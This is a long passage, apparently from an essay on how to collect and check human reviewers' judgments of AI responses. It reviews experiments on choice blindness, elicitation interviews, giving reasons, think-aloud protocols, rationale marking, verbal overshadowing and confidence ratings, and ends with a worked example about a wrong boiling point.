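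The interview seems to have helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even in the full results, the difference in immediate detections is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance, and that is before accounting for the same people contributing several trials.

### What else could have raised detection

Petitmengin and colleagues can largely rule out that students studied the faces harder because they expected an interview. Nobody knew when the interview was coming, and students spent no longer on the choices that led to one (2.9 seconds on average, against 3.5 for the others). The half-hour delay should also have made the faces harder to remember. Something between the choice and the second look at the photograph must therefore have raised detection.

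Several features of the interview could have raised detection of the swaps. The students had far more time to think about the face, and the interviewer repeatedly asked them to picture it. Petitmengin and colleagues attribute the higher detection rate to this repeated recall. They think the many "how" questions produced the detailed descriptions, but they don't credit those questions with the detections. If they are right, much of the interview may have been unnecessary for catching the swap.

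The order of events may matter more than the amount of rehearsal. With the usual question, a student sees the wrong face first and has to explain her choice while looking at it. An interviewed student first describes the face she chose, so when she turns over the card and sees the wrong one, she can compare it with her description. Describing the chosen face for a minute before turning over the card might work as well as the interview. Petitmengin and colleagues tried to even out attention by asking the students who weren't interviewed to look carefully at the photograph, but that only made them study the wrong face.

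The researchers also asked interviewed students a different question when showing them the photograph. "Tell me why you chose it" presupposes that the photograph is the right one, so a student with doubts must reject the question to voice them. After an interview, the experimenter instead asked whether seeing the photograph brought anything else back. In the interview that Petitmengin and colleagues publish in full, he invited the student to turn it over and "say what comes to you", which is much easier to answer with an objection.

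The interviewer also knew about the swap, because he had performed it himself. Petitmengin and colleagues considered having a second person do the interviews but decided against it, because one person had done both jobs in the Lund experiments and a change might have affected the trick. They report that they recorded every interview and checked that the interviewer hadn't suggested anything about the faces.

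These checks make obvious hints unlikely, but they can't exclude a change of tone or an expectant pause as the student reached for the card. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that an interviewer who wants the student to detect the swap would try harder to help her remember, which is the purpose of the interview anyway. However, a student who senses that the experimenter is waiting for something might make the same objection as one who remembers the face, without having learned anything from the interview. The card lay face down the whole time, so a colleague who didn't know what was on it could have asked the questions instead.

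The long questioning might itself also have aroused suspicion. A student who spends half an hour on one choice, after explaining others in under a minute, will realise that the researchers are especially interested in that photograph. When she then learns that they swapped some of the photographs, she has an obvious reason to suspect that one. Petitmengin and colleagues give an example of how students identified a photograph from memory: "This was when you asked me a lot of questions". Every interviewed choice was a swap, so anyone who reasoned this way would have been right.

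This casts doubt on some of the 12 retrospective detections among the 20. The researchers' top level partly addresses this problem, because it required students to say that something about the photograph had seemed wrong. But it includes students who said so only after learning about the swap, when they had a good reason to reinterpret a vague impression. The eight immediate detections are much better evidence.

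Petitmengin and colleagues argue that the interview didn't make students generally more watchful, because they were no better at detecting later swaps with the usual question. Detection of those swaps fell from 9 of 21 in the first position to 5 of 15 in the second and 2 of 12 in the third. The researchers suggest that students came to trust the experimenter and confused the growing number of faces. Some of the decline must also come from the students who objected and left. Whatever caused the decline, the interview could still have made a student suspicious of only the one photograph she had discussed for half an hour.

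### No interviews about genuine choices

None of the students had an interview about a choice that the researchers had left alone, so the interview's false-alarm rate is unknown. This is the most serious gap in the experiment. After imagining a face for half an hour, a student might find even the right photograph unfamiliar. The student in the published interview remembered both faces as larger than they were.

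Suppose that 5% of students would reject the right photograph after an interview, but only 0.5% after the usual question. For immediate detections, sensitivity (d′) would then be about 1.2 with the interview and 1.3 without it. The interview would have made students more willing to object, but no better at telling a wrong photograph from a right one. These false-alarm rates are invented. The true ones may be much more favourable to the interview, but the experiment can't show whether they are.

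The interview may have made participants more willing to object, since Grassi and colleagues found that people often notice swaps without reporting them. Petitmengin and colleagues explain their own result in a partly similar way. They think the usual procedure leads participants to trust the experimenter, while the interview gives them confidence in their own minds. That confidence could help a student who had noticed a swap to say so, even if her memory was no better.

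Reluctance to speak up is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Students who had said nothing after the usual question had several chances to speak up at the end, but they identified only 11 of the 43 swaps they hadn't already reported. If most of them had noticed the swaps and kept quiet, they should have identified more, unless they had forgotten by then, as often happened in Grassi's face experiment.

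A fairly small experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers could ask some participants to describe the chosen face for a minute with the card face down, give others the full interview, and then ask both groups the same open question when the card is turned over. Half of the cards in each group would be genuine, and the interviewer should not know which. *Descriptive Experience Sampling, the Explicitation Interview, and Pristine Experience* (Hurlburt, 2011) discusses a double-blind interview that Froese, Gould and Seth proposed for evaluating methods of this kind. The interviewer in such a test has not seen what the participant saw, so he can't steer her towards it.

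### Remembering the face and explaining the choice

The students could still recognise the wrong face after as much as 45 minutes of questions. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that the students must have had reliable memories of the moment of choice, and that their descriptions of how they chose were therefore reliable too.

This doesn't follow. A student who remembers choosing a dark-haired woman can tell that a photograph of a blonde isn't the one she chose, even if she doesn't know what drew her to the dark-haired woman or is mistaken about it.

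In the published interview, a student whom the paper calls Rodolphe gave a detailed account of a choice that had taken him two seconds. He said he had scanned the preferred face from the hair down to the jaw, felt a heaviness in his lungs, scanned the other face, and returned to the first. On this second look, he said, he imagined her on a high bar stool in front of a tall photographer. The view widened to include a window, and he stepped back until he reached a wall. He then put women from earlier pairs on the stool in her place, and decided that the photographs came from a small town.

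When he turned over the card, he said at once that it wasn't the one he had chosen. He was right about the face. But it is hard to believe that everything else he described happened in two seconds, and he said during the interview that he was exaggerating to help the interviewer understand.

Some of the detail may have come from the questions, which suggested possible answers. The interviewer asked whether the participant saw the woman as a photo or as a person, whether he imagined her somewhere, and whether she was sitting or standing. Petitmengin and colleagues later report that some students chose by treating the photograph as a person and imagining her in a particular place. The check for hints about the faces would not have caught this, since a question can influence how someone describes making a choice without hinting at anything about the face.

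Students' answers averaged about 2,900 words in the interviews, compared with 208 for the usual question. In the interviews, they also talked more about what they had done and less about the women. One student who was asked the usual question about a swapped photograph first said the woman's eyes were clearer than the other woman's, then decided they were perhaps nicer rather than clearer. She seems to have been working out her answer from the photograph in her hand. The interview prevents this because there is no photograph to look at. But a longer, more personal account isn't necessarily more accurate, especially when the interviewer keeps asking for more.

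Petitmengin and colleagues also treat consistency as a sign that the descriptions were authentic. The interview goes over the same moment many times, and they find it hard to imagine someone piecing together a coherent account without a real experience to guide them. But the interviewer helps make the account coherent by summing up what the student has said, asking how the parts fit together and giving the student a chance to repair contradictions. Rodolphe first said that the feeling aroused by one face was still present when he looked at the other, but later said that it had vanished by then. The change may have made his account more accurate or only more consistent.

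The researchers also apply the swap test unevenly. They take the students who detected the swap as evidence that the interview produces reliable descriptions. Yet they also accept the descriptions of three students who never detected it as authentic, because these were detailed and consistent. They suggest that these students chose by the feeling each face gave them and so kept no picture of it in mind. That may well be true, but if a student can miss the swap after describing her choice correctly, another can presumably detect it after describing hers wrongly.

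The students' accounts of how easy the choice was matched how long they took. Those who described it as immediate had taken 1.2 seconds on average, and those who described it as difficult had taken 4.5. But people can probably tell whether a choice was easy without a long interview.

The other finding concerns mental images. Some students said they had kept an image of one face in mind while looking at the other, or had mentally laid one face over the other. Seven of the eight students who detected the swap immediately after an interview had described such an image, and none of the students who missed it had. This links their accounts to something they did afterwards. But students who remembered the face clearly during the interview may have assumed that they had also pictured it clearly when choosing. The researchers don't say whether the person who classified the accounts knew which students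 had detected the swap. They suggest comparing such descriptions with recordings of eye movements, which would be a much stronger test.

### Can anyone check these descriptions?

McKilliam writes in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* that many people think it is difficult or even impossible to detect errors in what people report about their own consciousness. A swap trial avoids this difficulty only for the choice itself, since nobody has a record of, for example, whether Rodolphe felt a heaviness in his lungs.

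*On the possibility and reality of introspection* (2023), written by people who use the elicitation interview, argues that objections of principle are aimed at an abstract image of introspection, and that a concrete method can meet them in practice. This is a fair demand, but it means that the descriptions the method produces need practical tests. *Micro-Phenomenology as Experientially Based Access to Consciousness* asks how to make sure that people who put an experience into words are not merely constructing it, and the tests would have to answer that question.

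Heimann and colleagues, who include Petitmengin, are more cautious on this point than the 2013 paper. They write that the person re-enacts the original experience in the interview rather than fully recovering it, and that how the re-enactment differs from the original remains an open question. They accept that an interview can lead people to confabulate. To limit this, they tell interviewers to avoid leading questions, and they set aside answers that the interviewer may have prompted or that the person doubted. These rules would probably exclude several of Rodolphe's answers.

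They also list ways to check the results. A person's account should stay consistent as the interview goes over it again, similar patterns should appear in different people, and other researchers should find them too. Accounts could pass all of these checks and still be wrong, because people may draw on the common theories that Nisbett and Wilson described. If everybody believes that eyes make a face attractive, many people will mention the eyes even if the eyes didn't affect their choice.

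The remaining check is to compare the accounts with a different kind of measurement. Olivares and colleagues describe a study in which patients with epilepsy relived the moments before a seizure. Researchers could relate the sensations the patients described to electrical changes that occur in the brain before seizures. Accounts of reasons could most obviously be compared with the kind of weights that Morris and colleagues estimated from people's choices. If interviewed participants described what mattered to them more accurately than people who only filled in ratings, that would be good evidence for the interview. The 2013 experiment did not include this comparison because each interview dealt with one choice, and a single choice reveals very little about what caused it.

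The 2013 experiment repeated the Lund card trick, yet Heimann and colleagues describe it as a repeat of Nisbett and Wilson's experiment and write that its result can be interpreted as reversing their classic finding. Participants in 2013 didn't have to notice a hidden influence such as the position of the stockings, which a shopper couldn't have discovered however well she remembered her choice.

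Hurlburt's own method reduces reliance on memory in a different way. Participants carry a device that beeps at random five or six times a day, and they note what was in their experience just before each beep. An interview follows within about a day. Olivares and colleagues explain that Hurlburt wants to capture what a person was already aware of, whereas the elicitation interview is meant to bring out what the person hadn't noticed. His aim is more modest and leaves less room for invention, but his method would miss any influence the person was never aware of, the kind that most worries a developer.

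The elicitation interview's better-supported benefit is helping people remember which option they chose, but AI developers can already look up a reviewer's choice in the log. Knowing why the reviewer made that choice would be more useful, but the evidence that the interview reveals this is thin. The interview also takes 17 to 45 minutes per choice, so an interviewer could cover perhaps a dozen choices in a day, while a preference dataset may contain more than a hundred thousand.

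A developer could still use a few interviews to find out what to test. Suppose several reviewers relive a comparison and recall deciding halfway through the first response, then only skimming the second. They might be wrong, but the developer can test whether reading order affects judgments by showing the same pairs to other reviewers in the opposite order.

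## Trials of asking reviewers for reasons, checklists and confidence

A developer who can't spend half an hour interviewing a reviewer about each choice can instead use on-screen prompts to ask for a reason, a completed checklist or a confidence rating. These prompts take little time, but they risk reactivity, which means that the prompt changes the judgment it was meant to document. It can improve or worsen the judgment, depending on the type of question, its timing and whether the judgment has a right answer.

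To measure reactivity, researchers need a comparison group that isn't questioned about its judgments, because people's judgments also change without prompting. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled techniques of social influence and later labelled some of the same material again. Agreement between their old and new labels averaged only 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for the others. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since the annotators had practised in between. If a developer had added a box for reasons in the second round, she might have thought it caused changes that would have happened anyway.

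### Giving reasons before a rating

Timothy Wilson, who ran the stocking experiment with Nisbett, later tested whether looking for reasons can change people's preferences. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams. Experts had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's account of the procedure in the video journal JoVE. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their main university subject. The experimenter threw these sheets away, and a colleague who didn't know which group a student was in collected anonymous ratings.

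The ratings of students who hadn't analysed their reasons correlated with the experts' at 0.55, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. For students who had given reasons, the correlation was 0.11, which is close to no relationship.

Wilson and Schooler think that when people analyse their reasons, they focus on poor criteria and then use them to judge. A student may like a jam without knowing why. When she has to explain why, she thinks of something easy to put into words, such as how chunky it is, and gives chunkiness more weight than it had in her first reaction.

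The article in The MIT Press Reader raises two objections to drawing broad conclusions from this. First, the students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had just written, so they knew what they were basing their ratings on, even if the experts would have chosen a different basis. They may also have wanted to appear consistent. Second, most students tasted all five jams before they wrote anything, and may have mixed up or forgotten some of the flavours. In an early version, five people gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed better with the experts, but that is too few people to settle the matter.

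In a second study, 243 students read about nine psychology courses they could take, and Wilson and Schooler compared their preferences with the opinions of students who had already taken the courses. One group wrote down reasons for and against each course. Another rated how much every piece of information about a course affected their wish to take it. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, both groups were less likely than a control group to register for the highly rated courses, and rating every piece of information did more harm than giving reasons. The course ratings of the students who gave reasons didn't differ significantly from the control group's.

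A later experiment used people's own satisfaction as the standard, because people who disagree with experts about jam aren't necessarily wrong. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), 43 women at the University of Virginia chose a poster to take home. Two posters showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Before choosing, half of the women wrote why they liked or disliked each poster.

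In the control group, 20 of 21 women took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. On a nine-point scale, the control group rated the paintings 3.2 points higher than the humorous posters on average. Giving reasons reduced this difference to 0.6 points.

About 25 days later, a caller asked the women whether they still had the poster, whether it was on their wall and how much they liked it. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied, by roughly half a standard deviation. Wilson and colleagues suggest that giving reasons had changed the women's preferences only temporarily, and that they went back to their usual way of judging pictures once the poster was at home. The experiment was small, and only 40 women answered the call, but it measured bad choices by the women's own later satisfaction, not by anyone else's taste.

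A reviewer who has to explain her preference before she records it could make the same kind of mistake. It's easier to write that a response has clear headings than to say why its explanation works, so she may start to favour responses with headings. Wilson and colleagues expect this mostly among people who know little about the subject. They cite an earlier study in which giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not those of people who knew a lot. A physician may therefore be at less risk than a crowdworker when judging medical answers.

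But these experiments were about tastes and personal choices. A reviewer who has to explain why she trusts the figure of 78 °C may realise that she has no reason to, and look it up.

### Checklists and answers given in advance

The students who rated every piece of information about the courses were in effect using a checklist. Wilson and Schooler found that considering many attributes can moderate people's judgments, so that they distinguish less between the options. A long checklist for AI responses could have the same effect. Suppose it has ten yes-or-no items, each worth one point. The response with the wrong boiling point fails only the item on correct figures, and the response that recommends following the packet fails only the item on workable advice. Both score nine out of ten, although only the second leaves the user with hard pasta.

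A checklist can also direct people's attention to the wrong things. GPT-4 wrote a list of questions to help Recchia's participants test its answers, but the participants were no more accurate with it. A list written by someone who knows how such answers usually go wrong might work better, but the experiment didn't include one.

Developers could instead have reviewers commit to their criteria before they see any responses. Very general criteria would probably achieve little, because the priorities people stated in PRISM predicted their choices poorly. A reviewer who promises to put accuracy first can still judge the response she prefers to be the more accurate one. She has less room to do this if she commits to a specific rule, such as rejecting any response that gives a wrong temperature.

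She can also write down her own answer before opening either response. For the La Paz question, she might write that water boils there at about 88 °C, or look it up if she doesn't know. When she then reads 78 °C, she can compare it with a number she found without the AI's influence.

People who commit to a judgment first can still be misled by wrong advice. Chanda's physicians and the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* all recorded their own judgment before they saw the AI's, but both groups changed some correct judgments to wrong ones. The experts lost slightly more than they gained, with 38 changes from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so neither shows whether committing first protected people at all.

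But recording reviewers' answers before they see the AI's makes it possible to measure the AI's influence. Chanda and colleagues recorded their physicians' first answers, so they could count how many correct ones the physicians later gave up. Recchia's experiment has no such record, because participants saw GPT-4's answer before giving their own.

Research on older annotation tools gives some idea of what happens when people start from a machine's answer. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), annotators analysed the grammar of sentences either from scratch or by correcting the output of a parser, a program that analyses grammar automatically. Their accuracy was about the same either way, but they agreed with one another more when correcting the parser's output, because it influenced their judgments. Agreement between reviewers is therefore poor evidence of accuracy if they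 have all seen the same AI answer.

*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) reports a more favourable result. Expert annotators in two fields labelled texts with or without suggestions from fairly mediocre models. Nearly all of them worked faster than in an earlier round, but those with suggestions sped up more on average (35% against 21% in one field, 20% against 11% in the other). Agreement also rose in one field, and the researchers considered the bias from the suggestions negligible. Each comparison involved only five annotators, three with suggestions and two without, so individual differences could explain much of these results.

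### Thinking aloud, explaining and marking the evidence

A developer can also collect information while the reviewer is still deciding, by asking her to think aloud, which means saying whatever is going through her mind without explaining it. She might say "boils at 78, needs longer than the packet, fine", and the recording would show that she read the wrong number and didn't question it. If the developer asks her to explain each step, she has to give explanations that may not have been in her mind.

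In *How to Study Thinking*, Ericsson and Simon ask when adults can think aloud without changing the course of their thinking, and whether asking people to explain their thoughts can make those thoughts more coherent. They had predicted in 1980 that thinking aloud would not change performance but that explaining would. Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this prediction in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants in total. Each study compared people who talked during a task with people who worked in silence.

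The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than those who worked in silence. All the methods tended to make people slower.

Ericsson was testing his own theory, but the pooled result is hard to dismiss. However, it concerns performance, and a person who talks while working could reach equally good answers by a different route. There are also exceptions, such as a 1992 experiment cited by Wilson and colleagues, in which people who tried to put their solutions to insight problems into words did worse than people who didn't. The answers to such problems tend to come suddenly, so there may be few intermediate steps to talk about.

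Explaining improved performance in the meta-analysis but made students worse judges of jam. The most likely reason is that explaining your work on a problem can reveal a mistake or a missing step, while explaining why you like a jam can only reveal more features of the jam. If so, asking for explanations should help most when reviewers check facts, code or calculations, and be riskiest when they compare style. The meta-analysis didn't cover reviewers of AI outputs, so this is a guess.

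A reviewer can mark the passage that supports her judgment instead of explaining it in her own words. Researchers who build datasets call the marked passage a rationale. *ER-Test* (2022) compared crowdworkers who only labelled texts with others who also marked the words supporting their label. Agreement on the labels, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.74 without the marking and 0.70 with it. Nine computer science students showed similar trends.

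A difference of 0.04 gives little reason to think that marking evidence helps or harms agreement. The researchers had also removed workers who submitted empty or careless responses, so the comparison can't show whether the extra work makes people careless. Workers can also agree on a wrong label, so higher agreement wouldn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

Workers who only marked words agreed with one another more about which words mattered (0.78) than workers who also chose the label did (0.66). People who choose different labels may mark different words, which would explain part of this difference. A developer who wants to use the marks as data should therefore compare them only between reviewers who reached the same verdict.

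Marking evidence also takes time. *ER-Test* paid workers $0.25 per text for a label and $0.35 for a label with marked words, based on a rough estimate of how long each would take. Marking every supporting passage in a long document takes far longer. For *ERASER* (2019), annotators spent an average of 5 minutes on a film review, 31 minutes on a medical document and 21 minutes on a text of up to 1,500 tokens. Workers received $1.50 for each text in the last group, or about $4.30 an hour, because the researchers had underestimated the time needed. AI responses are often only a paragraph long, but one extra minute for each of the 160,800 pairs that Wu used for training would add 2,680 hours.

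In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), annotators read a claim with five pieces of evidence, marked the important words in each, chose a label and then briefly explained it. This order makes it harder to pick a label first and then search for words to defend it, although annotators may still make up their minds before they start marking. The study didn't try the opposite order, so it doesn't show whether marking first leads to better labels. The researchers first tried using crowdworkers, who had trouble opening the right link and understanding the task. After several attempts, the researchers instructed two students in person instead, and one of the researchers was the third annotator.

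Marking evidence mainly makes judgments easier to audit. If a reviewer marks a sentence that gives a boiling point as her reason for calling a response accurate, a colleague can look up that one figure instead of checking the whole response. But like a written reason, the mark doesn't prove that the sentence influenced her.

### Describing something from memory

Asking a reviewer to describe what she saw after she has made a judgment can interfere with her memory, at least for faces. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a set of photographs than those who had listed US states and capitals. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing, after the idea that the words obscure the visual memory.

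The effect was smaller when many laboratories repeated the experiment for the *Registered Replication Report* (2014). People who described the robber 20 minutes after the video were 16 percentage points less likely to pick him. When they described him straight after the video, the difference was only 4 points, and 10 of the 31 laboratories found the opposite effect.

The robber was among the photographs every time. *On the Applied Implications of the “Verbal Overshadowing Effect”* points out that people may therefore have become worse at recognising him, or only more cautious about picking anyone. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, separated the two by giving half of their participants photographs that didn't include the robber. (This is Brent Wilson, not the Wilson of the jam and poster studies.) Nearly 3,900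 people took part in their four main experiments, where some saw six photographs at once and others saw a single one.

| | Picked the robber: no description | Picked the robber: description | Picked an innocent person: no description | Picked an innocent person: description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six photographs, described at once | 49% | 52% | 11% | 9% |
| Six photographs, described after 20 minutes | 62% | 38% | 9% | 7% |
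| One photograph, described at once | 65% | 57% | 29% | 18% |
| One photograph, described after 20 minutes | 68% | 43% | 25% | 17% |

With six photographs, the figures for innocent people are estimates of how often a single innocent suspect would be picked.

In all four experiments, people who had written a description picked fewer innocent people, so describing the robber made them more cautious. Writing a description made them worse at telling the robber apart from other people only when they wrote it after a 20-minute delay. For single photographs, d′, a measure of sensitivity, was about 0.9 without a description and 1.1 with an immediate one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the experiment with the delayed description, d′ fell from about 1.1 without a description to 0.8 with one. *ROC analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect* also found lower sensitivity after an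 ordinary description than without one.

Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes attribute the effect of timing to the content of the descriptions. Later descriptions contained fewer features that distinguished the robber from the other men, so people who relied on them had less useful information. To test this, they gave the descriptions to 128 new participants who hadn't seen the video and asked them to pick the robber from eight photographs. With an immediate description, 14% succeeded, compared with 3% with a late one. Guessing would have produced about 13%, so even the immediate descriptions were of little use. The difference is also based on very few correct picks, roughly nine against two.

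These experiments can't exclude the simpler possibility that the late description may have done harm because it was still fresh in people's minds, not because their memory of the face was already old. People who described the robber late saw the photographs immediately afterwards, whereas those who described him straight after the video first spent 20 minutes on a puzzle or game.

Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues, in *Nonlinear effect amplification*, varied the timing more finely, but again the later people wrote their descriptions, the sooner they saw the photographs. They showed the video to 4,501 American adults, who saw the photographs 25 minutes later and wrote for five minutes in between. Describing the robber 5 or 10 minutes after the video made no difference to correct picks, but doing so after 15 or 20 minutes lowered them by 6 to 7 percentage points. In a second study, with 3,174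 people, they placed the start of this drop between 12 and 14 minutes.

At 20 minutes, the whole decline came from a rise, from 23% to 39%, in the share of people who wrongly said that the robber wasn't there. Among those who picked a photograph, 39% were right whether or not they had described him. At 15 minutes, however, accuracy among those who picked someone fell from 39% to 32%, so caution doesn't fully explain the decline.

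This extra caution matters for the elicitation interview about faces, whose false-alarm rate is unknown. If describing a face makes people more willing to say "that isn't him" even when it is, it may also make them more willing to reject a photograph they actually chose.

Verbal overshadowing is less of a risk for reviewers of written AI responses, because the text is already in words and they can repeat some of it exactly. The risk should be greater for generated images and voices. In pilot tests, Protzko and colleagues found the effect on desktop computers but not on phones or tablets, so it may also depend on details that seem unimportant.

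### Confidence and accountability

Asking people how sure they are can be useful even if they are overconfident. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 judgments. She is 95% sure of 80 of them, of which 72 are right, and 70% sure of the other 20, of which 10 are right. She is overconfident in both groups, but she is still right more often when she is more confident. If a colleague rechecks only the 20 less certain judgments, he will examine 10 of her 18 mistakes.

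Eyewitness experiments suggest that confidence can indicate accuracy. When people in the two single-photograph experiments were at least 90% sure they were looking at the robber, they were right 80% to 87% of the time. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes conclude that a witness's confidence predicts her accuracy far better than whether she had described the face.

However, the robber was in about half of those photographs, and confident identifications would be right less often if he were rarer. If 87% of them are right when he is in half the photographs, only about 6% would be right if he were in 1 in 100 and people otherwise behaved the same. Confident reports of errors in AI outputs would also be right less often as the errors became rarer.

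The evidence on AI outputs is less encouraging. Rechecking only uncertain judgments would miss the wrong answers that Wen's reviewers accepted with 100% confidence. Recchia's participants also grew more confident in wrong answers, though less than in right ones, so their ratings had some use. Persuasive errors, which a developer most wants to find, are also the most likely to leave a reviewer feeling sure.

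Developers should also ask reviewers about the particular judgment rather than their general ability. People's opinions of their own ability were a poor guide in both the face experiment and the studies by Morris and colleagues.

Reviewers might take more care if they had to answer for their judgments. A developer can hold a reviewer accountable for the outcome, by comparing her verdict with a right answer found later, or for the process, by having her show how she reached it. None of the experiments described here compared the two. The closest evidence concerns rewards, which are a weak substitute for having to answer someone's questions. Neither the voucher offered to Grassi's participants nor the shoppers' free jam clearly led people to catch more swaps.

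Holding reviewers accountable for outcomes requires a right answer, which most preference labels don't have, and could punish a careful reviewer for bad luck. Holding them accountable for their process avoids both problems, but only if the developer asks for something it can check. If a manager will read a reviewer's reasons, the reviewer has an incentive to write reasons that sound good, and perhaps to choose the response that is easier to defend. In the poster experiment, giving reasons changed the women's choices even though they had been promised that nobody would collect the reasons.

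For everyday review, a developer could run a small version of the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. She would tell reviewers in advance that she will ask which claims they checked, and then inspect a random sample of their answers.

### Four questions about one wrong answer

Suppose a reviewer has compared the two responses about cooking pasta in La Paz. One correctly says that the pasta needs longer than the time on the packet, but wrongly gives the boiling point of water there as 78 °C. The other recommends following the packet. She prefers the first, and her preference label is arguably right because that response gives the better advice, but she doesn't notice the error. The developer then asks her four questions.

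| Question | Her answer | What someone else can check |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you prefer it? | "It explained the effect of altitude." | Whether the response contains such an explanation |
| Which sentence did you check, and against what? | "The one about cooking longer, against a recipe site." | Whether the site says so, and whether she opened it |
| What did the other response say? | "To follow the packet." | Whether this matches the stored text |
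| How sure are you? | "90%." | Whether she is right about nine times in ten when she says this |

Her reason accurately describes the response, but nobody can tell from a single choice whether the explanation of altitude persuaded her. It also gives no hint of the error, and a developer who reads it might conclude that she had examined the physics.

Her answer to the question about checking is more revealing because it leaves out the boiling point. The developer knows that nobody has verified that figure and can send it to someone who will. If the reviewer had claimed to have checked it against a table of boiling points, the developer could open the table, find 88 °C and know that she had misread it or hadn't looked. An answer of "I didn't check anything" would be just as useful, as long as reviewers don't lose pay for giving it.

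By recalling the other response, the reviewer shows that she read it, or at least its main point. Her recall doesn't show whether the response she preferred is correct, but it could expose a swapped record without requiring her to complain. If the log lists the packet response as her choice and she describes that response as the one she rejected, the developer can see the contradiction even if she is too polite to mention it or assumes she misclicked. The developer has to ask her before the screen shows any supposed choice, because otherwise she may look at the response labelled as hers and work out what the other one must have said.

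Her confidence is ambiguous, because she may be 90% sure that the first response is better or 90% sure that it contains no errors. She would be right that it is better but wrong that it contains no errors, so the developer has to specify which claim her confidence should refer to.

The order of the questions also matters. If the developer asks the reviewer which sentence she checked, she may look up the boiling point only then, which helps the final verdict but hides that she had approved the response without checking it. The developer should therefore first record her preference and confidence, then ask about the other response, and finally ask what she checked. If she then wants to change her verdict, the developer can store the new one beside the old one.
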